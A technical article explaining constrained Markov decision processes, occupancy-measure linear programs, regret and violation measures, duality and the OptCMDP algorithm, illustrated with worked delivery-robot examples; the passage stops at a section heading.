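# Optimistic planning under constraints with linear programs over occupancy measures

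## Decision problems with a budget, and what it means to learn in one

Optimistic planning under constraints is a family of reinforcement learning methods for an agent that must earn reward in an unfamiliar environment while keeping an expected cost, such as damage or energy use, within a budget. Before each attempt at its task, the agent solves a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The solution jointly gives the most favourable model of the environment consistent with the agent's data and the best plan for that model. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) worked out the method for tasks of fixed length in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, and much of the later literature uses their definitions.

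### States, actions and backward induction

These problems are built on a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. An episode starts in a fixed state s₁ and lasts H steps. At step h the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a and receives a reward whose mean rₕ(s,a) is between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to state s' with probability pₕ(s'|s,a). These probabilities form the transition model p. They depend on the current state, action and step, but not on how the agent got there. After step H the environment resets.

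A policy π assigns a probability πₕ(a|s) to every action in every state at every step. It is deterministic if it always puts all the probability on one action, and randomised otherwise. The value V(π; r, p) is the expected total reward over one episode when the agent follows π in model p. The expectation is over the randomness in both the environment and the policy's choice of actions. V(π; r) is shorthand for the value when p is the true model.

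In an invented example, a delivery robot acts for H = 2 steps. At step 1 it goes fast or slow. Going fast earns 0.5 and leads to a tidy loading bay with probability 0.6 and a cluttered one with probability 0.4. Going slow earns 0.1 and leads to the tidy bay with probability 0.9 and the cluttered one with probability 0.1. At step 2 the robot unloads, which earns at most 1 in the tidy bay and at most 0.2 in the cluttered one.

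When the model is known, backward induction finds the best policy. It starts at the last step and works towards the first, computing for each state the best value still attainable from there:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ { rₕ(s,a) + Σₛ' pₕ(s'|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁(s') }, with V = 0 after step H.

This is the Bellman equation. For the robot, the step-2 values are 1 and 0.2. Going fast is worth 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.18, and going slow is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02, so the robot should go fast. There are A to the power SH deterministic policies, far too many to compare one by one, but backward induction needs only on the order of HS²A operations. Backward induction works because the best continuation from a state doesn't depend on what happened earlier, which is also why some deterministic policy is always optimal.

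### A budget on the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds I costs to this picture. Taking action a in state s at step h incurs, besides the reward, a cost of type i with mean between 0 and 1, and the expected total of each cost must stay within its budget αᵢ:

maximise V(π; r) over all policies π, subject to V(π; cᵢ) ≤ αᵢ for i = 1, …, I.

Suppose that going fast causes 0.8 units of wear, that nothing else the robot does causes any, and that the budget is 0.4. Always going fast exceeds the budget, and always going slow uses none of it. The best policy flips a fair coin to choose between fast and slow, which gives an expected wear of 0.4 and an expected reward of 1.10. No deterministic policy within the budget does as well.

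Efroni and colleagues stress that the optimal policy of a constrained Markov decision process may have to randomise, and that Bellman's principle may fail. Backward induction chooses the highest-value action in each state separately, so it cannot account for a budget shared across all states and steps. Planners therefore solve a linear program whose unknowns are occupancy measures, the probabilities that a policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

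The constraint limits the expected cost of an episode, so a single run can exceed the budget. Half of the coin-flipping robot's runs cost 0.8, twice what the budget allows, and the policy is still feasible. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about an industrial process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The cost there penalizes entering the overheated region, and the constraint keeps the average penalty low over many episodes without forbidding any particular excursion. The constraint still limits bad runs a little, because costs are never negative and so, by Markov's inequality, the probability that a run costs ten times the budget or more is at most one in ten. Designers who need firmer control of rare, high-cost runs can constrain a different quantity, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes.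 A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs. Limiting the plain expectation is natural for wear or energy, which simply add up, but for crashes it amounts to choosing an acceptable crash rate.

### Acting on the best plausible model

Now suppose the agent does not know p. It plays K episodes, choosing a policy πₖ before episode k and recording the states, actions, rewards and costs that follow. It may not know the mean rewards and costs either, but these are easier to estimate than p. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), knowing the rewards in advance does not change the leading terms in the amount of data required.

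If the agent has taken action a in state s at step h a total of n times, it can estimate the probability of moving to s' by p̄ₕ(s'|s,a), the fraction of those n visits after which the environment moved to s'. Averages of n independent draws typically miss the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the agent can put a confidence interval of about that width around each estimate. Efroni and colleagues use a half-width of roughly √(p̄(1−p̄)/n) + 1/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. If 60 of the robot's first 100 fast trips ended in the tidy bay, this gives 0.6 ± 0.06. After 10,000 trips with the same frequency, it gives 0.6 ± 0.005. The confidence set consists of all transition models whose probabilities lie within every interval. The omitted constants and logarithms make the intervals wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a small δ chosen beforehand, the true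 model lies in the set in every episode.

An agent that trusted its averages could get stuck. If the robot's first few fast trips all happened to end in the cluttered bay, it would value going fast at 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, below the 1.02 it expects from going slow. It would never go fast again, so it would never collect the data that could correct the mistake. Under optimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent avoids this by planning as if the most favourable model in the confidence set were true. An action it has hardly tried then keeps a high estimated value until evidence lowers it.

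Why this works takes only a few lines, at least without constraints. Let V⋆ be the best value in the true model and Ṽₖ the value that the optimistic plan promises in episode k. As long as the true model is in the confidence set, Ṽₖ ≥ V⋆, because the planner could have picked the true model and its best policy. Hence

V⋆ − V(πₖ; r) ≤ Ṽₖ − V(πₖ; r).

The left side is the reward lost in episode k, and the right side is the amount by which the plan overestimated its reward, so the agent loses little when the overestimate is small. When it is large, the optimistic model must differ noticeably from the true one at states and actions that πₖ tends to visit, so the agent is likely to gather data where its intervals are wide. Large losses therefore cannot continue for long. Over n visits to one combination of state, action and step, the widths add up to about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than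 2√n. The KH visits are divided among SAH such combinations, and the sum is largest when they are divided equally, which gives at most 2H√(SAK). The interval widths also contribute further factors of H and S, but total loss still grows like √K, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) applies this principle in UCRL2, an algorithm for tasks that never reset and where the goal is a high average reward per step. UCRL2 replans whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Its planner, extended value iteration, repeats the Bellman update with an extra maximisation inside it. For each state and action, the planner moves as much probability as the confidence set allows from the next states with the lowest current values to the one with the highest. If the robot's estimated probabilities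 for going fast are 0.6 and 0.4, and the set allows a total absolute change of 0.2, the planner uses 0.7 and 0.3, which raises the value of going fast from 1.18 to 1.26. One sweep over all states and actions takes on the order of S²A operations once the states are sorted by value.

With probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2 earns at most 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)) less reward over T steps than the best policy. D is the diameter of the MDP, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the quickest policy. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm loses at least 0.015·√(DSAT) in expectation on some MDP, which left a gap of a factor of about √(DS). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) recounts that later algorithms have matched the corresponding lower bound for episodic tasks without constraints,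 which is of order √(SAH³K). The paper also explains why the sharper proofs do not carry over directly to tasks with constraints. One standard argument assumes that the optimal policy is also optimal from every later step onwards, which may not be true under a budget. Extended value iteration has a similar difficulty because it relies on a single ranking of the next states from best to worst, whereas a CMDP has one ranking by reward and another by each cost, and these can disagree.

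### Regret and violation, signed and positive-part

A learner in a CMDP can fail by earning too little or by spending too much. Regret is the reward lost relative to π⋆, the best policy that respects the constraints, and violation is the expected cost in excess of the budget. The signed totals over K episodes are

regret = Σₖ ( V(π⋆; r) − V(πₖ; r) ), violation = maxᵢ Σₖ ( V(πₖ; cᵢ) − αᵢ ).

The positive-part totals replace each term x in these sums with [x]₊ = max(0, x), so only the bad episodes count. Many papers call the signed totals weak and the positive-part totals strong. Suppose the robot always goes fast in episode 1 and always goes slow in episode 2. The benchmark is the coin-flipping policy, with reward 1.10 and cost 0.4.

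| | Expected reward | Regret | Expected cost | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, fast | 1.18 | −0.08 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Episode 2, slow | 1.02 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Signed total | | 0 | | 0 |
| Positive-part total | | 0.08 | | 0.4 |

Regret is negative in episode 1 because the fast policy exceeds the budget, while the benchmark has to stay within it. Without constraints, regret cannot be negative, since no policy beats the optimum. As Efroni and colleagues point out, a limit on the total positive-part violation implies the same limit on the total signed violation, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the robot could alternate between fast and slow forever, and its total signed violation would be zero after every second episode. If the positive-part violation stays below C√K for some constant C, then at most C√K/ε episodes can exceed the budget by more than ε, so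 the share of such episodes goes to zero as K grows.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, argue for the positive-part version with the example of a vehicle that hits a wall, since overly careful driving in the next episode does not make up for the crash. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add power grids, where repeated overruns build up mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe overruns may do irreversible harm. These examples are persuasive, but they call for a stronger guarantee than the positive-part total provides, because that total still measures expected cost under each episode's policy. A robot that flips its coin in every episode has zero violation under both the signed and positive-part totals, yet about half its runs cost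 0.8, just as they do for the robot that alternates. Under the positive-part total, however, a learner cannot offset a thousand episodes of over-budget policies with a thousand episodes of timid ones. This matters in practice because some algorithms that handle the constraint with a penalty alternate between the two kinds of policy and have guarantees only for the signed totals.

The case for counting only positive parts is less clear for reward than for violations. Müller and colleagues grant that one could let extra reward in one episode offset a shortfall in another while allowing no offset for violations. They justify counting only positive parts for both with a setting where whoever pays the agent caps the payment at what a policy that obeys the constraints could earn. The agent gains nothing from reward above the cap, so its loss in each episode is exactly the positive part of the shortfall.

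How hard it is to stay within budget depends also on how much room the constraints leave. The Slater margin measures this room:

ζ = max over π of minᵢ ( αᵢ − V(π; cᵢ) ).

ζ is the largest slack that any policy can leave in all constraints at once. The robot attains ζ = 0.4 by always going slow. Many analyses assume ζ > 0, meaning that some policy stays strictly within every budget, but they don't assume that the learner knows such a policy. Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms require only that some policy meets the constraints.

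The margin ζ directly affects how much data a learner needs. To guarantee that its final policy stays within budget, a learner has to allow for errors in its cost estimates, typically by planning with a smaller budget α − Δ. If Δ exceeds ζ, no policy fits the smaller budget. With a single constraint, Liu and colleagues find a policy within ε of the best reward. Ignoring logarithms, this takes about SAH³/ε² episodes if the policy may exceed the budget by ε, and about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the budget at all. In the second case, halving the margin quadruples the bound.

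## Planning with a known model: the linear program

A delivery robot collects one parcel per episode and carries it by a short or a long route. The parcel is urgent with probability 0.4 and ordinary with probability 0.6, and the robot sees which kind it has before choosing a route. The short route earns 2 for an urgent parcel and 1 for an ordinary one, but it scrapes the robot with probability 0.5. The long route earns nothing and never causes a scrape. The expected number of scrapes per episode may not exceed 0.25. The robot knows all these numbers, so it can plan without learning anything first.

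As a CMDP, the problem has H = 2 steps. At step 1 the robot is at the depot, where its only action is to collect the parcel. At step 2 it is in the state "urgent" or "ordinary" and picks a route. A reward of 2 exceeds the usual limit of 1, but halving all rewards would not change the best policy. There are four deterministic policies:

| Short route for | Expected reward | Expected scrapes |
|---|---|---|
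| no parcels | 0 | 0 |
| urgent parcels only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| ordinary parcels only | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| all parcels | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Two of them stay within budget, and the better one earns 0.8 but leaves a fifth of the budget unspent.

### Occupancy measures and flow

A planner could try to optimise the probabilities πₕ(a|s) directly, but expected reward is not linear in them. The chance of reaching a state at step 3, for example, is a sum of products of the policy's probabilities at steps 1 and 2. A change of variables removes the products. Let qₕ(s,a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there. These HSA numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. The expected reward at step h is the sum of qₕ(s,a)·rₕ(s,a) over states and actions, and expectations add up over steps, so

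V(π; r) = Σₕ Σₛ Σₐ qₕ(s,a) · rₕ(s,a).

The same formula with cᵢ in place of r gives each expected cost. Both are linear in q.

Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. Probabilities cannot be negative, and the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. Together with the budgets, these conditions give the linear program for a CMDP, here as Efroni and colleagues state it, but with rewards to maximise:

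maximise Σₕ Σₛ Σₐ qₕ(s,a) · rₕ(s,a) over q, subject to

- budget: Σₕ Σₛ Σₐ qₕ(s,a) · cᵢ,ₕ(s,a) ≤ αᵢ for i = 1, …, I
- flow: Σₐ qₕ(s,a) = Σₛ' Σₐ' pₕ₋₁(s|s',a') · qₕ₋₁(s',a') for every s and every h ≥ 2
- start: Σₐ q₁(s,a) = 1 for s = s₁, and 0 for every other state
- non-negativity: qₕ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every h, s and a.

From a solution q, the planner recovers a policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state:

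πₕ(a|s) = qₕ(s,a) / Σ_b qₕ(s,b).

If the total is zero, the policy never reaches the state, so any action will do. Running this policy reproduces q exactly. At step 1, the policy's state probabilities match q's totals because of the start condition. If they match at step h, multiplying them by πₕ(a|s) gives qₕ(s,a), and the flow condition then makes them match at step h+1. Every feasible q therefore comes from a policy, so the program optimises only over policies.

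The argument also covers policies that depend on past states and actions. Their occupancy measures satisfy the same flow conditions, so some policy that depends only on the current step and state has the same q, and therefore the same reward and costs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, proves the corresponding fact for tasks that run forever with discounted rewards. Using the history therefore cannot improve on the program's optimum, though a randomized policy can do better than every deterministic policy that meets the constraints.

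### Solving the delivery problem

Write u for the probability that the parcel is urgent and takes the short route, and o for the probability that it is ordinary and takes the short route. The flow conditions leave 0.4 − u and 0.6 − o for the long route. The program becomes

maximise 2u + o, subject to 0.5u + 0.5o ≤ 0.25, 0 ≤ u ≤ 0.4 and 0 ≤ o ≤ 0.6.

Doubling the budget row gives u + o ≤ 0.5. Since u ≤ 0.4, 2u + o = u + (u + o) ≤ 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so no policy within budget can earn more than 0.9. The choice u = 0.4, o = 0.1 reaches this bound and causes exactly 0.25 scrapes. The recovered policy sends all urgent parcels (0.4/0.4 = 1) and one in six ordinary parcels (0.1/0.6 = 1/6) by the short route.

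In this example, an urgent parcel on the short route earns 4 per expected scrape and an ordinary one earns 2, so the planner can use the budget on urgent parcels first and the rest on ordinary ones. This greedy shortcut works because each episode contains only one real decision. In longer tasks, an early action changes which opportunities the agent meets later, and the flow conditions account for this effect.

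### What breaks in Bellman planning

Backward induction would settle the ordinary parcel by comparing the two routes for that parcel alone. Under the budget, the right choice depends on how often urgent parcels arrive:

| Probability that the parcel is urgent | Expected scrapes from urgent parcels | Probability of the short route for an ordinary parcel | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.7 |
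| 0.4 | 0.20 | 1/6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |

When a robot holds an ordinary parcel, no urgent one will come in that episode. Its rewards, risks and remaining steps are the same in all three rows, but its best behaviour differs because the budget applies to the average over all episodes, including those in which an urgent parcel comes.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse a similar case that Haviv published in 1996. A process starts at x and, with probability 0.5, enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where action a earns $10 per step and action b earns $20 but puts the process in bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. Planning from x rules out b, because the expected share would be 0.5 ×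 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. An agent that started at y could choose b without breaking the limit. The optimal policy from x is therefore not optimal from y.

Chong and colleagues restore the principle by adjusting the constraint as the process unfolds. The policy remains optimal at y if the limit there is the part of the original limit that the rest of the process does not use. In Haviv's case this is 5%, since 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. The same correction works for the robot. Urgent parcels account for 0.2 expected scrapes per episode, which leaves 0.05 for the 60% of episodes with ordinary parcels, or 1/12 of a scrape each. With that limit, the best probability of taking the short route is (1/12)/0.5 = 1/6, as before. However, the planner needs the whole optimal policy to compute these limits, so backward induction cannot start from them.

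Haviv objected that a sensible limit should not depend on events that can no longer happen. Chong and colleagues strengthen the objection with the example of a person who wins a fortune in a lottery with a tiny probability ε and wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. If ε is below 1/11, the optimal plan has the winner squander everything, because winners are too rare to affect the average. Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold on every run, but then no policy is feasible in his own example, where half the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states. Chong and colleagues would instead limit only the consequences of decisions that the agent controls.

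For the delivery robot, this could mean a separate limit of 0.25 expected scrapes for each kind of parcel. The robot would then use the short route half the time for both kinds and earn 0.7 instead of 0.9. The owner may well want separate limits if each scrape endangers people on the route, but if scrapes only add to a repair bill, the loss of 0.2 brings no benefit. The linear program can include one budget row or two, but the owner has to choose which is appropriate.

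### How much randomness an optimal policy needs

With I budgets, some optimal policy needs at most I more actions than a deterministic one. The proof counts the positive entries of q.

Adding a slack variable to each budget row, equal to the unspent budget, turns every row into an equation. Among all optimal solutions, we choose one with as few positive variables as possible and look at the columns of coefficients that multiply those variables. If these columns were linearly dependent, we could shift the positive variables a little along some line, in either direction, without breaking any equation. Because the solution is optimal, the reward could not rise in either direction, so it would be constant along the line. Shifting until a variable reached zero would then give an optimal solution with fewer positive variables, which contradicts our choice. The columns are therefore independent,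 so there are at most as many of them as there are rows in which they have non-zero entries.

Suppose the policy reaches N combinations of step and state. The flow row of any other combination has only zeros in these columns, since a non-zero entry would carry probability into it. That leaves N flow rows and I budget rows, so at most N + I variables are positive. Each of the N combinations needs at least one action, which leaves at most I positive variables for additional actions. Each budget that isn't fully spent uses one of these for its slack, so only fully spent budgets can require randomness. The robot's policy reaches three combinations (the depot, urgent and ordinary) and has four positive entries: 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The extra action is the second route for ordinary parcels.

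The bound also holds beyond episodic tasks. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves it for long-run averages, where the agent never needs to randomise in more states than there are constraints. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) extends it to discounted problems with infinitely many states and shows that the agent can also stop randomising after some step. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same counting argument to show that an agent maximising the conditional value at risk of its reward needs at most one randomisation.

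Even a single random choice in a policy can be unwelcome. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which makes its decisions hard to justify or explain. But requiring a deterministic policy makes planning much harder. The post proves that even just checking whether a deterministic policy can meet the constraints is NP-hard, so a fast general method for this check would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

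The proof turns a graph with N vertices into a decision problem in which states are vertices and actions are edges. Leaving a chosen vertex earns 1, and each later step halves the value of rewards. A deterministic policy that returns to that vertex every m steps earns 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵐ) in total. Two constraints can force this total to equal 1/(1 − 2⁻ᴺ), which only a tour through all N vertices achieves, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem. The robot's problem also becomes hard if there are many kinds of parcel, because choosing which kinds always take the short route, with no coin flips, is then the knapsack problem of picking the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit.

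A policy can also avoid coin flips by alternating between actions. For a single constraint on a long-run average, the 1989 paper shows that a round-robin policy, which varies its actions in a fixed pattern, is optimal. The robot could likewise take the short route with every sixth ordinary parcel. This meets the budget on average, but in any episode where the next ordinary parcel is due for the short route, the expected cost is 0.5, a positive-part violation of 0.25.

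### The price of a scrape

The bound of 0.9 came from adding up constraints: one copy of u ≤ 0.4 and two copies of the budget row. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that searches for the combination of constraints giving the tightest such bound. For a CMDP, the dual has a value vₕ(s) for each step and state and a price λᵢ for each cost:

minimise v₁(s₁) + Σᵢ λᵢαᵢ over v and λ ≥ 0, subject to

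vₕ(s) ≥ rₕ(s,a) − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ,ₕ(s,a) + Σₛ' pₕ(s'|s,a) · vₕ₊₁(s') for every h, s and a, with v = 0 after step H.

For fixed prices, the smallest values that satisfy these inequalities are those of ordinary backward induction with reward r − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ. The dual objective is thus the best value the agent can earn when it pays for its costs, plus a refund of λᵢαᵢ for each budget. A policy that stays within budget pays no more than the refund, so the total is an upper bound on its reward at any prices. For the delivery robot the bound is

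g(λ) = 0.25λ + 0.4 · max(0, 2 − 0.5λ) + 0.6 · max(0, 1 − 0.5λ).

The dual function equals 1.4 at λ = 0, 1.15 at λ = 1, 0.9 at λ = 2 and 0.95 at λ = 3. Its minimum, at λ = 2, equals the best attainable reward. Strong duality guarantees this equality for every linear program that has an optimal solution.

The Lagrange multiplier on the scrape budget is therefore 2, so a small increase in the budget raises the robot's reward by twice that amount. For example, raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.26 lets the robot earn 0.02 more by sending more ordinary parcels along the short route. The multiplier is 2 for any budget between 0.2 and 0.5. Below 0.2, the budget is too small to send every urgent parcel along the short route, and the multiplier is 4. Above 0.5, the robot can always take the short route, and the multiplier is 0.

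Slack in the budgets limits how high the prices can be. If some policy leaves slack of at least x in every budget, then at the optimal prices, its reward plus x times the sum of the prices cannot exceed the optimal reward. The prices therefore sum to at most the optimal reward minus that policy's reward, divided by x. In the example, the optimal reward is 0.9, and always taking the long route earns 0 and leaves slack of 0.25, so the price of a scrape is at most 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. Problems with a small Slater margin can have very high prices, which matters for dual methods because they search for the right price while they learn.

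A planner who knew the price would still need the constraint, because backward induction at that price doesn't single out a policy that is optimal within the budget. At λ = 2, an urgent parcel on the short route is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot should take it. An ordinary parcel is worth 1 − 1 = 0 by the short route and 0 by the long one. Every way of handling ordinary parcels is optimal at this price, including always taking the short route, which exceeds the budget, and never taking it, which earns only 0.8. The price identifies where the robot may randomise but doesn't determine the probability 1/6. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt.

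Chong and colleagues show that a Bellman equation holds in a CMDP, at every state the optimal policy can reach, once the reward includes a penalty for using each budget, weighted by that budget's Lagrange multiplier. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), a paper on learning without exceeding the budget, states that a CMDP has no Bellman equation, which is true of the original reward. A policy that satisfies the equation for the penalized reward is optimal if it also stays within budget and uses in full every budget whose multiplier is positive. For the robot, these two extra conditions fix the probability at 1/6. They concern the policy as a whole, so the planner cannot check them one state at a time.

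### Carrying the budget in the state

One reply to all this is that the state was incomplete. If the robot also tracked how much budget it had left, its best action would depend only on the enlarged state, and dynamic programming would work again. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, shows that this is correct for limits that must hold on every run. If b is the remaining budget and each action has a fixed cost, then

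Vₕ(s,b) = maxₐ { rₕ(s,a) + Σₛ' pₕ(s'|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁(s', b − cₕ(s,a)) }, with V = −∞ whenever b < 0.

This is an ordinary Bellman equation, and a deterministic policy solves it, but it enforces the limit on every run rather than on average. A limit of 0.25 scrapes on every run would keep the robot off the short route, because a single scrape would exceed it, and the reward would fall from 0.9 to 0. Piunovskiy notes that every-run limits often leave no feasible policy. They suit problems where the agent hands out a resource in known amounts.

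The enlarged state space can also be big. If all costs are multiples of 0.01, a budget of 5 gives 501 possible levels, and three such budgets give about 126 million combinations for every original state. With arbitrary costs, each history can lead to a different total, so the number of levels may grow exponentially with H. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduces the number of enlarged states by building them forwards from the start and keeping only totals that can occur.

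Piunovskiy describes a method by Chen and Blankenship that restores dynamic programming for an expected-cost budget, which subtracting past costs alone does not do. Along with its action, the agent chooses a new limit for each possible next state. The expected value of these limits plus the cost of the current step must not exceed the current limit. At the depot, the robot would assign a limit of 1/2 to the urgent state and 1/12 to the ordinary one, giving an expected value of 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/12 = 0.25. The optimal values are then 2 and 1/6, for a total of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.9.

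Dynamic programming therefore recovers the right answer, but the planner must compute a function of a continuous limit at every state and step, and choose up to S new limits for every action. *Constrained Markovian decision processes* (Piunovskiy and Mao, 2000) instead defines the state as the probability distribution over original states together with the remaining expected budget, which is also continuous. The linear program needs only HSA unknowns and HS + I rows, so it is usually the better tool for a finite model and one fixed budget.

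Carrying the budget in the state is more attractive when one policy has to serve many budgets. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara and colleagues (2019) let the policy output both the action and the next budget, but the next budget does not depend on which state comes next. If the delivery robot had to fix one budget before seeing its parcel and keep to it for either kind of parcel, it would earn 0.7, the same as under separate limits.

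Other recent work subtracts costs from a budget as they occur. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds one budget variable per type of cost to the state of an agent that learns from recorded data. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) writes the remaining budget into the text that an AI agent reads at each turn, and reports that budget-aware behaviour carries over to budgets not seen in training. Both let the agent react to the costs already incurred in a run. The linear program's policy has no reason to do this, because the program constrains only the average cost.

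### From operations research to reinforcement learning

The linear program is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces it to three papers from 1960. D'Epenoux treated discounted rewards, while De Ghellinck and Manne treated long-run average reward in models where every deterministic policy keeps returning to every state. Dynamic programming could also solve these problems. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, formulated tasks of fixed length as linear programs and pointed out that this lets a planner add many side constraints that dynamic programming would handle only with difficulty.

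Derman's 1970 textbook has a chapter on state-action frequencies, the long-run counterpart of occupancy measures, and on problems with constraints. Kallenberg regards that chapter as the starting point for research on constrained MDPs. Derman showed that a policy that doesn't change over time is sufficient if the process eventually settles into a single group of states under every deterministic policy. Hordijk and Kallenberg later found that when the process can settle into several separate groups, the agent may need a policy that changes over time, although it still needs no memory of past states. This older work often calls the program over values the primal and the program over frequencies the dual, the reverse of the usage in constrained reinforcement learning.

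Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought together occupancy measures, linear programs and Lagrange multipliers, and became the standard reference. Efroni and colleagues cite it for both the linear program and strong duality. This theory assumes that the planner knows p. When the agent has to estimate p, the flow conditions multiply unknown transition probabilities by unknown occupancies, so the program in q is no longer linear.

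## OptCMDP: one linear program over all plausible models

Suppose the only unknown in the delivery robot's task is σ, the probability that the short route scrapes it. Data from past trips put σ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the true value is still 0.5. To make the scrape part of the transition model, we add a third step to the episode, where the robot is either in the state "scraped", with cost 1, or in the state "intact", with cost 0. Let w be the probability that the parcel is urgent and goes by the short route. The probability that this happens and the robot is scraped is then w·σ. The planner chooses w, and an optimistic planner chooses σ as well.

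With this product in the program, the average of two feasible solutions may be infeasible. For example, one feasible solution has w = 0.4, σ = 0.4 and a scrape probability of 0.16, and another has w = 0.1, σ = 0.6 and a scrape probability of 0.06. Their average has w = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and a scrape probability of 0.11, which is infeasible because 0.25 × 0.5 is 0.125. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) note in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the same product makes optimistic planning non-convex in its original form, even without a budget. OptCMDP, the first algorithm Efroni and colleagues propose, removes the product with a second change of variables.

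### One variable for policy and model

Let zₕ(s,a,s') be the probability that the agent is in state s at step h, takes action a and then moves to s'. For a policy with occupancy measure q in a model p̃,

zₕ(s,a,s') = p̃ₕ(s'|s,a) · qₕ(s,a).

These S²AH numbers form the extended occupancy measure. Summing z over the next state gives q, so expected rewards and costs are linear in z. The flow condition now equates the probability of leaving a state with the probability of having entered it, and contains no transition probabilities.

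The planner still has to make sure that z comes from a plausible model. If p̄ is the estimated probability of a transition and β the half-width of its confidence interval, then p̃ must lie between p̄ − β and p̄ + β. In terms of z, p̃ₕ(s'|s,a) is the ratio of zₕ(s,a,s') to Σ_y zₕ(s,a,y), where y runs over all next states. A bound on a ratio of unknowns is not linear, but the denominator is never negative, so we can multiply through by it:

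(p̄ₕ(s'|s,a) − βₕ(s,a,s')) · Σ_y zₕ(s,a,y) ≤ zₕ(s,a,s') ≤ (p̄ₕ(s'|s,a) + βₕ(s,a,s')) · Σ_y zₕ(s,a,y).

The data fix p̄ and β before planning starts, so both inequalities are linear in z. Let r̃ be an optimistic estimate of the reward and c̃ᵢ an optimistic estimate of cost i. The extended linear program is then

maximise Σ zₕ(s,a,s') · r̃ₕ(s,a) over z, summing over all h, s, a and s', subject to

- budget: Σ zₕ(s,a,s') · c̃ᵢ,ₕ(s,a) ≤ αᵢ for i = 1, …, I
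- flow: Σₐ Σₛ' zₕ(s,a,s') = Σₛ' Σₐ' zₕ₋₁(s',a',s) for every s and every h ≥ 2
- start: Σₐ Σₛ' z₁(s,a,s') = 1 for s = s₁, and 0 for every other state
- non-negativity: zₕ(s,a,s') ≥ 0 for every h, s, a and s'
- plausibility: the two interval inequalities for every h, s, a and s'.

A solution contains both a model and a policy:

p̃ₕ(s'|s,a) = zₕ(s,a,s') / Σ_y zₕ(s,a,y), πₕ(a|s) = Σₛ' zₕ(s,a,s') / Σ_b Σₛ' zₕ(s,b,s').

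Running this policy in this model reproduces z. The proof is the step-by-step argument for a known model, with p̃ in place of p. Only combinations of state and action that the plan never reaches need extra care, because there both ratios can become 0/0 and the interval inequalities hold trivially. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) completes the model at such combinations with any distribution that fits the intervals. Conversely, every policy in every plausible model gives a z that satisfies all the conditions except perhaps the budgets. The program therefore searches over exactly the pairs of a policy and a plausible model.

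This construction comes from Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), who studied a problem without budgets in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*. They wanted to run online mirror descent, a gradient method, over occupancy measures when the transition model is unknown, so they defined the measure on triples to make one table of numbers determine both the policy and the model. Efroni and colleagues added the budget constraints, which are linear in z, so the problem remains a linear program. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) uses the same construction in two algorithms. Bura and colleagues and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) use it with modified rewards and costs to learn without exceeding the budget.

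### The delivery robot's optimistic plan

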